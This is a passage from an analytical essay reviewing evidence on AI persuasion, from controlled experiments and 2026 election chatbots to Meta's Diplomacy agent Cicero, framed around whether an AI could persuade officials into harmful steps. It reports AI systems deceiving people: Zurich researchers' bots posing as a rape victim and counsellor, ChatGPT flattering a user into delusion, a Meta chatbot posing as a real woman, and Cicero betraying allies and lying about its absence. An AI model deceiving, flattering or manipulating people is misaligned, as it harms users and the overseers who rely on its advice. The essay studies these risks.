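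Two 2025 studies found little or no clear advantage from microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to a particular person or group. Many people worry about it more than about a flood of facts, and an AI can do it cheaply for millions of people. Most scholars accept that it works, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the 2025 study of 19 models, personal information about the listener added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added more than one point. Instructing the models to use facts added about five times that average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

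This is only partly reassuring. The personal information consisted of the participant's initial rating, a written explanation of it and, for some methods, nine facts such as age, sex and party. An AI companion that has read someone's private messages for a year would have far more information, and these experiments didn't test that. Even the supposedly untargeted versions were adapting to the participant, because any AI in a conversation can respond to what the other person has just written.

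The 2025 study also found that bigger models persuade better. On average, ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to the attitude shift. How companies refine a model after its initial training seems to matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers could also improve small models cheaply. They trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent the person that reply. This raised the attitude shift of a model small enough for a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. The result is relevant to the worry about misuse because it means a propagandist would not need access to a leading company's best system.

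### The price in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 study with an AI that could search the web. Its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to do worse. The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims more than 12 percentage points lower than the older version's. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts, its share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false, compared with an average of 16 per cent across all conditions.

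David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told Scientific American that when a model runs out of accurate evidence, it "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims". If he is right, falsehoods are a side effect of trying to say a great deal and do not themselves make the AI persuasive. One of the study's tests supports this explanation. A model told to use invented information made slightly more false claims than one told to use facts, but was no more persuasive.

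Making false claims doesn't seem to hurt a persuader, either. In the experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The trade-off does not always hold, since some models in those experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. In the 2025 study, training a small model on examples of successful conversations raised its accuracy but did not make it more persuasive. An argument made entirely of accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, as Rand remarks in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

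### Voters and campaign advertisements

People usually hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about the details of policy, so elections are a harder test. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team had instructed the AI to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

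The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the conversations shifted people by about 10 points, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. About one in ten Canadian and Polish voters said they had moved from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 Americans, according to The Spokesman-Review. Perhaps fewer Americans were still open to persuasion after such a divisive campaign.

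The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning alone does not make people immune (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai worry that an AI can spread false claims unevenly even when explicitly told to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). In this study, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false statements than models that argued for left-wing ones (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions*).

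An AI changes little for campaigns unless it does better than the ways they already have of reaching voters. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college fees. Others discussed the question with an AI. The video raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3. These figures count people who took a side, so they are not comparable with attitude shifts.

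The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page instead of the video. They instead estimated the video's effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants. They estimated that the video would have moved 5.9 per cent of people, while the AI moved 13.6 per cent. Claude models were the most persuasive on both issues.

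The AI took up far more of people's time than the immigration video did. It wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, which take two or three minutes to read, and participants also had to type their own replies. The video may well have been more effective per minute of attention. If so, a campaign would do better with the video when it can hold voters' attention for only thirty seconds, and with the AI when it can start a conversation.

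### Getting people to act

An AI that needs human helpers has to change what people do, and opinion ratings may not predict people's actions well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, including ones on nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

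Talking to the persuasive AI, rather than having a neutral conversation, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI was less successful at getting people to do tedious work. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average. That effect disappeared when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

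The versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably collect more signatures. The researchers compared the effects on support and on signing across 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, and found no significant correlation in either. With so few versions, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.5. In the second experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue changed opinions most but raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 points. The instruction that raised it most, by 23.7 points, let the AI mix several techniques, including helping people plan when and how they would act, and starting with small requests before making larger ones.

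The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it got its extra signatures mainly from people who did. This suggests that an AI that needs accomplices may do better by finding sympathisers than by converting opponents. Finding sympathisers takes strategic skill, so the result gives some support to premise 3, that strategic and persuasive abilities strengthen each other.

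In their fourth experiment with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The AI, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. In the revised version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as "more than 3x" as effective. In the June version, which Clark summarised in *Import AI 462*, they wrote "nearly 3x" and reported a gap of 10.8 pence instead of 14.7.

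The exact multiple is not very reliable because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap is much more certain, at between 11 and 18 pence. The amounts were also tiny, and the money was a bonus that participants had only just received. Their willingness to give 20 pence of it to a famous charity does not show that they would break a rule at work because an AI asked them to.

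### How long the effects last

Opinions drift back after a conversation ends. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. In the experiments with experts, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the attitude shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

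These figures show that a single conversation changes policy opinions only slightly in the long run. They also help answer the common doubt that participants in persuasion experiments may just report what they think the researcher wants to see. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would be unlikely to last for months. They don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the change in opinion, which matters for a system that people talk to every day, such as Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. But a persuader who needs someone to act immediately doesn't need the effect to last.

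An earlier experiment found a more durable change in beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost impossible to shift. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory and explain why they believed it. The researchers gave the explanation to an AI and told it to argue the person out of the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. One possible reason is that the AI answered the specific evidence each person found convincing. The same method can be used to argue for false conclusions, and according to Hackenburg and colleagues, later research has shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

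### Whether people resist an AI less

Part of AI's advantage may come from how people behave when they think they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

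Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with an AI, because they regard its position as fixed. This makes them easier to persuade, because someone who argues back has to think of new reasons for their own view. Tomaino reports results from three changes to the experiment that support this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not reply to.

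By contrast, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 participants, found no significant difference in how far the same AI reduced people's beliefs when it was presented as an AI tool or as a human expert. The two results may be compatible. Tomaino's participants thought the human was someone like themselves, while people in this study who were told they were talking to a human thought that person was an expert. They may have had as little hope of changing an expert's mind as an AI's.

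People can also be more resistant to an AI if they distrust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct popular misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

Tomaino's work raises the possibility that slowing the AI down reduced its lead partly by making it seem more human, and not only by leaving it with fewer facts. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human, and people may argue more with a partner they take for a person. The researchers had not told participants what they were talking to, but a 294-word reply in under a second strongly suggests an AI. The number of facts probably mattered as well, because even among the human persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds.

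## Whether that persuasion works outside experiments and against people's interests

The participants in the experiments had agreed to pay attention to the AI, which persuaders can rarely count on. A canvasser, for example, may first have to convince someone to listen at all. Tadepalli calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion". The participants had signed up to read long messages full of facts, and Tadepalli suspects that people willing to do that don't hold their opinions very strongly. The participants also treated the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

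The participants also had little at stake. Someone who tells a researcher that they now support a policy loses nothing and can change their mind back the next day. Premise 2, that an AI can get people to act as it wishes often enough, therefore depends on two abilities that the experiments mostly didn't test: getting the attention of people who haven't offered it, and getting them to act against their own interests.

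### The prediction about self-interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. As with forecasting, their reason is that people are already near the limit. The prediction matters to their wider argument because they think AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

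Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of AI persuasion often ignore self-interest. For example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* asked some participants only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Other participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often give to charity of their own accord, so the test is little evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous task. The same objection applies to the Save the Children experiment, where, as Linch points out, the donations were fractions of a pound.

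One experiment came closer by paying people for correct quiz answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a wrong answer, it misled people more successfully than human persuaders with a financial incentive to do the same, and the quiz takers earned less as a result.

The quiz takers in that experiment acted against their own interests without knowing it, as fraud victims do. A woman who moves her savings into a fake investment fund thinks she is getting richer, and persuading her to burn the money would be far harder. It is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers both kinds of persuasion or only the second, in which people know they are harming themselves. The worry about AI mostly requires the first kind, since an official who approves an unsafe system will usually believe it is safe. If the prediction covers only the second kind, it could be right and the danger would hardly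 change.

*Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026) compared how well AI and human authors persuaded people to do both sensible and foolish things. The AI was better at changing attitudes, intentions and what people would share on social media, though its lead was smaller for attitudes and behaviour than for sharing. But people who intend to do something foolish may not go on to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor list limited patience among the minor human weaknesses that a test might need to allow for, but it may not be minor. A machine can talk to the same person every day for a year without getting tired or bored. This might be its most important advantage in persuasion, and a test that allowed for human impatience would exclude it.

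### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 had a strong reason to use any persuasive power AI could offer. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads, and Republicans lost heavily.

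The true figure is probably higher. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers found such ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes and other AI visuals. They would miss an ad if nobody had reported or disclosed its use of AI and its visuals looked ordinary.

Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won a Senate seat in Texas. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid writes that the data AI companies gathered during these elections will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. The experiments on microtargeting suggest that such narrow targeting may gain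 them little.

These AI-made video ads are a poor test of the experimental results, because AI's clearest advantage in experiments came from conversation, and a video can't respond to a viewer's objections. Chatbots that exchange text messages with voters are a fairer test.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes political campaigns using language models to text voters. A campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used such a system even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

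Few voters replied. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters responded and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand people targeted. The response rate was lower in Wisconsin, where a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters before a state Supreme Court election in April. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

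Marty Santalucia of the company Vector Political gives a higher figure. He says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also says the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per hundred texts. Both could be true if the company texted most people several times. But he has a product to sell, and nobody else has checked his numbers.

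A low reply rate is weak evidence of how well the AI argues. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. So most voters ignored a person's text and never encountered the AI. A woman in Cleveland who received up to five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed". A better chatbot would not have helped, because she did not want to start a conversation.

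### What the absence of a visible effect can show

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument can rule out a large effect, but not the small one that the experiments imply. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7 per cent reply, and the AI wins over one in 25 of those who reply, the share of Americans who came to support its candidate in the election experiment published in *Nature*. The campaign gains 680 votes. Even if all of them came from the opponent, the margin would change by less than 0.14 percentage points. A four-point polling error would hide an effect nearly thirty times as large, so the election results would look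 the same even if the experiments were right about what happens in a conversation.

Election results also have too many causes to reveal one small influence. In Wisconsin, the candidate whom the chatbot supported won easily, but it would be unreasonable to credit her victory to about 10,000 text conversations. The Republicans' defeat doesn't show that their ads had no effect, since they might have lost by more without the ads. A campaign could measure the effect of its texts by sending them to a random half of its list and surveying both halves afterwards.

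The missing effect does count against stronger claims. Campaigns had money, a deadline and access to good models, so if anyone could use a commercial chatbot to change most voters' minds, somebody would probably have done it and the results would show it. Cost estimates are also consistent with a more modest effect. Simon reports a calculation by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would save a campaign about a quarter to a half, but its opponents can buy the same software.

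The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that even good material will probably have small effects because voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb. But it says AI content could matter more where people have little other information, such as in a local race that no newspaper covers.

AI can also harm an election without moving votes. In Rafferty's *Scripps News poll* (2026), 43 per cent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Someone can believe a fake video and still vote as they had planned, and people who never realised they were fooled would not know to report it. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an ad's emotional effect can last even when viewers recognise it as synthetic. The law professor Nathaniel Persily worries more that dishonest people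 will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

### Covert influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda campaigns face fewer ethical limits than candidates do, and they haven't had much success either. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024 and described by Tadepalli, rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, and some had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because no one else was replying.

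The report is more than two years old and covers only operations that OpenAI caught. A successful operation would be harder to recognise, because real people would repeat its messages. Still, the failures suggest that the operators lacked an audience that trusted them, since they could already produce fluent text in any language. Tadepalli makes a similar point about hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that a post from an unknown account has changed anybody's mind.

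### Forethought's overall estimate

In an October 2026 assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch tries to combine the experiments with this field evidence, and places AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly construed. By the median professional, Linch means an ordinary salesperson making sales or an ordinary diplomat negotiating, not a master such as Henry Kissinger.

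Linch thinks the experiments alone would justify a higher estimate. They may understate what current models can do, since practical and ethical limits restrict how hard researchers can push a model to persuade. But outside experiments, AI persuasion seems much rarer and less effective than professional-level ability would suggest, with some notable exceptions. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the experiments and calls the resulting uncertainty moderate.

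Forethought's single rating covers a broad set of abilities, and AI may be far better than professionals at giving reasons in writing but much worse at getting a stranger to read them. Field results depend on both how well AI persuades and how often people ask it to. A professional salesperson has an employer's name and a product, and an AI with both might do better without becoming more skilful. Forethought's estimate is therefore more useful as a description of AI's present influence than as a limit on what a well-placed AI could do.

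### The Zurich trial

The strongest field evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that should not have been run the way it was. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

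According to Linch, the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of replies from the same forum. If persuasive ability follows a bell curve, the two results are about 1.3 standard deviations apart.

Lying may explain part of the difference. The accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They also tailored some comments to personal details that another model had guessed from the user's past posts. Linch was struck more by how easily the models lied than by the percentile. He argues that the deceit makes the trial more realistic, because an AI that sought power would also cheat.

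No one on the forum had agreed to take part, though the researchers had told the AI that users had given informed consent. Some users had discussed painful subjects with people who did not exist. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators made the trial public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers abandoned their plan to publish.

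Because the researchers never published the full study, outsiders can't check how they chose the posts or calculated the percentile. The setting also made persuasion easier. The users were unpaid and unaware of the experiment, which answers part of Tadepalli's objection, but they had come to the forum to hear the other side and had nothing to lose by awarding a delta. The trial shows that AI can do well at persuading people who want an argument, but it didn't test people who don't want one or who have something to lose by being persuaded.

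### People who talk to a chatbot for weeks or months

Some people have been seriously harmed by believing a chatbot. In 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. It convinced him that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption that protects the internet. He asked dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. He sent warnings to government agencies. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

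Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook in New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke, exchanged romantic messages with a Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to visit her, and died in March 2025. Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots for months. The companies dispute that their products caused the deaths, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbots.

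In these cases, unlike in the donation experiments, people acted plainly against their own interests. The chatbots also didn't have to compete for attention, since the users kept coming back. But the cases don't show that AI is better than people at this kind of persuasion. Con artists and cult leaders have ruined many lives, and no one knows how often a human companion would have had the same effect as the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without anything like this happening.

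ChatGPT also had no plan that Brooks's emails were meant to advance, and the harm its agreeableness caused him benefited no one. An AI with strategic skill could look for people who were lonely or easily flattered and ask them for something it needed. These cases make it more plausible that some people would comply, but they can't show that an AI could find those people.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

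In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that mass persuasion often falls short because people are less gullible than most of us suppose. He reasons that if believing others had usually harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. It survived because people can filter what they hear.

Mercier calls this ability open vigilance. Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe and consider the reasons offered for it. They also judge whether the speaker is likely to know and means well. When these checks give them no reason to change their minds, people tend to keep their existing view. On this account, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to accept.

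Mercier replies that people often don't act on the strange things they believe. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumour that children were being held captive in a Washington pizzeria. Hardly any of them acted as if they really thought so. Some left bad reviews online, and one man went there with a rifle. Mercier's distinction between beliefs people profess and beliefs they act on is a good reason to distrust experiments that measure only ratings on a scale.

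Vigilance protects most people most of the time, which is enough to defeat a campaign that needs half the voters. But as the man with the rifle also shows, it is not enough to stop a persuader who needs only one accomplice. Vigilance may offer the least protection against an AI that has earned trust by its results, because the listeners Mercier describes sensibly rely on sources that have proved competent and well-meaning.

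### How far up the levels of superpersuasion AI could go

Mercier's argument is more convincing against some kinds of superpersuasion than others. On the five-level scale that ends in arbitrary behavioural control, the case for each level is weaker than the case for the one below it.

AI has clearly reached the subhuman level of persuasion, where it persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman. It might get stuck there because people know they are talking to an AI. Early cinema audiences crouched when a train came towards the camera, but later audiences didn't run for the exits as films got better. A mother can get her son to send flowers partly because she'll be sad if he forgets, while he can close his laptop on a chatbot without worrying about its feelings. Some people do care what a chatbot feels, however, as Wongbandue's case suggests.

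An AI at the ordinary human level of persuasion would match the best salesman at a local car dealership. People reach this level even though most spend perhaps 1 per cent of their time learning to persuade, so a system trained on expert knowledge of every subject should too. The counterargument is that a salesman can offer a test drive, while an AI has little of its own to trade. The experiments suggest that AI has already passed this level in written argument, but the campaign texts suggest that it hasn't when it must first attract attention.

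Charismatic leaders such as Steve Jobs and Rasputin have given people entirely new goals, so this kind of persuasion is possible. An AI might do it without unusual eloquence if it ran a company or a government so well that people wanted to follow it. But such leaders owe much to their circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their son's haemophilia, and other people at court saw his influence and murdered him. Leaders with mass followings have also needed posters, broadcasts or a stage, and an AI would need somebody to give it an equivalent.

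The fourth level, called hypnotic, has a lower and an upper form. An AI that could reach the third level could easily reach the lower form by running more copies and tailoring the message to each listener, unless its owners restricted its access to people. Tailoring may also add little, because advertisers already divide audiences into groups, and a hundred types of listener might cover most of the differences between people.

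In the strongest version of this concern, the AI gets people to do things they would never normally do, through seemingly uncanny means. People sometimes act out of character and can't explain why, and a system with enough data might learn what triggers this. Ordinary hypnosis, the nearest human example, gives little reason to expect such power. It works on suggestible people who are ready for it, and apparently can't make them hurt themselves or others.

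The argument for arbitrary behavioural control, the top level, is that some brain state must precede every possible action, so the only difficulty is producing that state. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they did it by putting light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shining light on it directly, which is very different from talking. A seizure is also a breakdown of normal brain activity, and much simpler than walking across a room to pick something up. The brain may be as chaotic as the weather, and a conversation reveals too little about it to calculate which words would work. Attackers can fool image-recognition programs with tiny changes to a picture, but knowing the program's internal numbers helps them greatly, and no one has the equivalent for a human brain.

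When Caplan denies that ten words could make him kill himself, he is denying that persuasion can reach this top level. Nothing in the experiments or the field evidence contradicts him. Brooks was persuaded over 300 hours, and he was trying to save people, not harm himself.

### A few people who already listen

Almost all of this evidence concerns strangers or crowds. The safety argument depends on influence over far fewer people, such as those who approve the release of a model, sign contracts or command soldiers, and who already consult an AI at work. If 500 such officials rely on the same system and it can talk one in a hundred into a harmful step, it has five accomplices. That effect would not show up in surveys of voters or in national election results.

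The obstacle that stopped the campaign chatbots is also absent, because the official starts the conversation and wants the answer. Officials may even have a selfish reason to follow the AI's advice, since a decision that goes wrong is easier to defend if they followed an adviser with a good record than if they overruled it.

Officials have protections against persuasion that participants in an experiment don't. They know their subject, they have colleagues and lawyers who may object, and a bad approval can end a career. These protections might work very well. The reply shows that data on mass persuasion can't settle premise 2, but nobody has measured how often officials would agree to what an AI proposes.

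Researchers could measure this kind of persuasion without repeating what happened in Zurich. They could recruit experienced managers or retired officials and warn them that an adviser might mislead them during the study. Each participant would run a simulated agency for six weeks and earn a bonus based on how well it did. The adviser would give honest and useful advice for most of that time. Then, on a randomly chosen day, it would recommend a step that broke the agency's safety rules and would cost the participant most of the bonus.

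Some participants would have an AI adviser and others a trained human with the same information and the same track record. A third group would meet the AI only on the day of the bad advice, to show how much its track record mattered. The researchers would count how many people took the step, how many checked it first and how many reported the adviser. If one in ten followed the human and one in five followed the AI, about 200 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Afterwards the researchers would explain everything and pay every bonus in full. An independent board would exclude vulnerable people and could stop the study at any time.

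Such a study would test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction more directly than a charity donation does, because participants would believe they could lose real money. It could still understate the AI's persuasiveness, because the warning would make participants more suspicious than a busy official normally is, or overstate it, because people may take more risks with a simulated agency than with a real one. Researchers could estimate the warning's effect by varying the time between the warning and the bad advice.

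## Cicero and later systems that both plan and negotiate

Most of the evidence so far concerns either strategic skill or persuasion. Cicero, a program built by Meta, needed both because it played the board game Diplomacy against people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains how it worked (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022).

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. A player wins by holding more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise each other anything but don't have to keep their promises. Everyone then submits orders, which take effect at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and because the countries start fairly evenly matched, players need allies to get ahead. Winning therefore seems to require both the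 strategic skill to work out which moves would help and the persuasiveness to get other players to make them.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Programs can master chess and Go by playing against themselves, but this works less well in a game that involves cooperation. A program that has played only against copies of itself may learn to play in ways that human allies can't follow. Meta had seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did badly against several human players. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore also trained Cicero on 125,261 games that people had played online. About 40,000 of these games included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in total.

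Cicero began by predicting what the other players would do. It used a model that imitated human players, given the board and the conversation so far, and then adjusted the result to allow for self-interest. In simplified form, the predicted chance of an action a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the chance that the imitation model gives the action, Q(a) is the action's value to the player, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose the imitation model gives Turkey an 80 per cent chance of keeping a truce and a 20 per cent chance of attacking, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to Turkey. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 22 per cent. With λ at 0.1 it rises to 40 per cent, and with λ at 0.02 to 97 per cent.

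The imitation model based these predictions partly on messages, but Cicero did not try to judge directly whether a message was a lie. In one game, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet would retreat, and withdrew its own. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90 per cent and attacked.

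Next, Cicero chose the orders that would do best against the predicted moves, with a slight preference for orders that fitted what it had said. It then gave its language model a plan to write messages from, containing Cicero's own orders and the orders it sought from the recipient. For the recipient, Cicero picked the orders that helped Cicero most among those the recipient was likely to accept. A plan to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's help might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

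Finally, filters removed bad messages. One group of filters caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another caught only 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the plan. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and removed those that would leave Cicero worse off, such as a message that revealed an attack to its target.

Planning improved the messages. Experts judged 93 per cent of them consistent with Cicero's plan even before filtering, compared with 76 per cent for a language model given neither the plan nor the state of the board. They rated 37 per cent of Cicero's messages as notably good by human standards, compared with 21 per cent for the simpler model.

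### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, about double the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five games. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. This is a strong human level of play, but it doesn't show that Cicero was superhuman.

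The website told users that an AI might take part in some games, but not that Cicero was playing in theirs. No player voiced a suspicion during a game, though one did in a chat afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the league's five-minute limit on each round of negotiation helped Cicero pass as a person, because people in a hurry also make mistakes.

### The dispute over honesty

Meta tried to make Cicero honest. Its researchers tied each message to the orders Cicero was planning at that moment, and they trained it to match messages to plans using games in which the players did not seem to be lying. They described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

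Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found counterexamples in the game transcripts. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, told Germany that they were ready to attack. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Another time, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

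Cicero could send a message that matched its plan and still betray the recipient a few minutes later. Meta counted a message as matching a plan if the two players would most likely carry out that plan without further messages. But other players usually sent more messages, and Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received one. Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, truthfully tells Austria that Italy's army will stay in Venice. Two minutes later, Germany offers to help attack Austria, and an attack becomes Cicero's best plan. When the turn ends, Cicero attacks. Austria still believes the old message, and the filter that protects Cicero's position would probably have removed any correction.

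The promise would have had little effect on the new plan. Cicero added 0.003 × ln τ(a) to the value of each of its own possible actions, where τ(a) is the action's probability under the imitation model. If a promise made an attack a hundred times less likely than staying put under that model, attacking would lose only 0.014 relative to staying put. A betrayal worth 0.1, like Turkey's in the earlier example, would more than make up for that. Cicero also didn't calculate how a betrayal would affect its relationship with the victim later.

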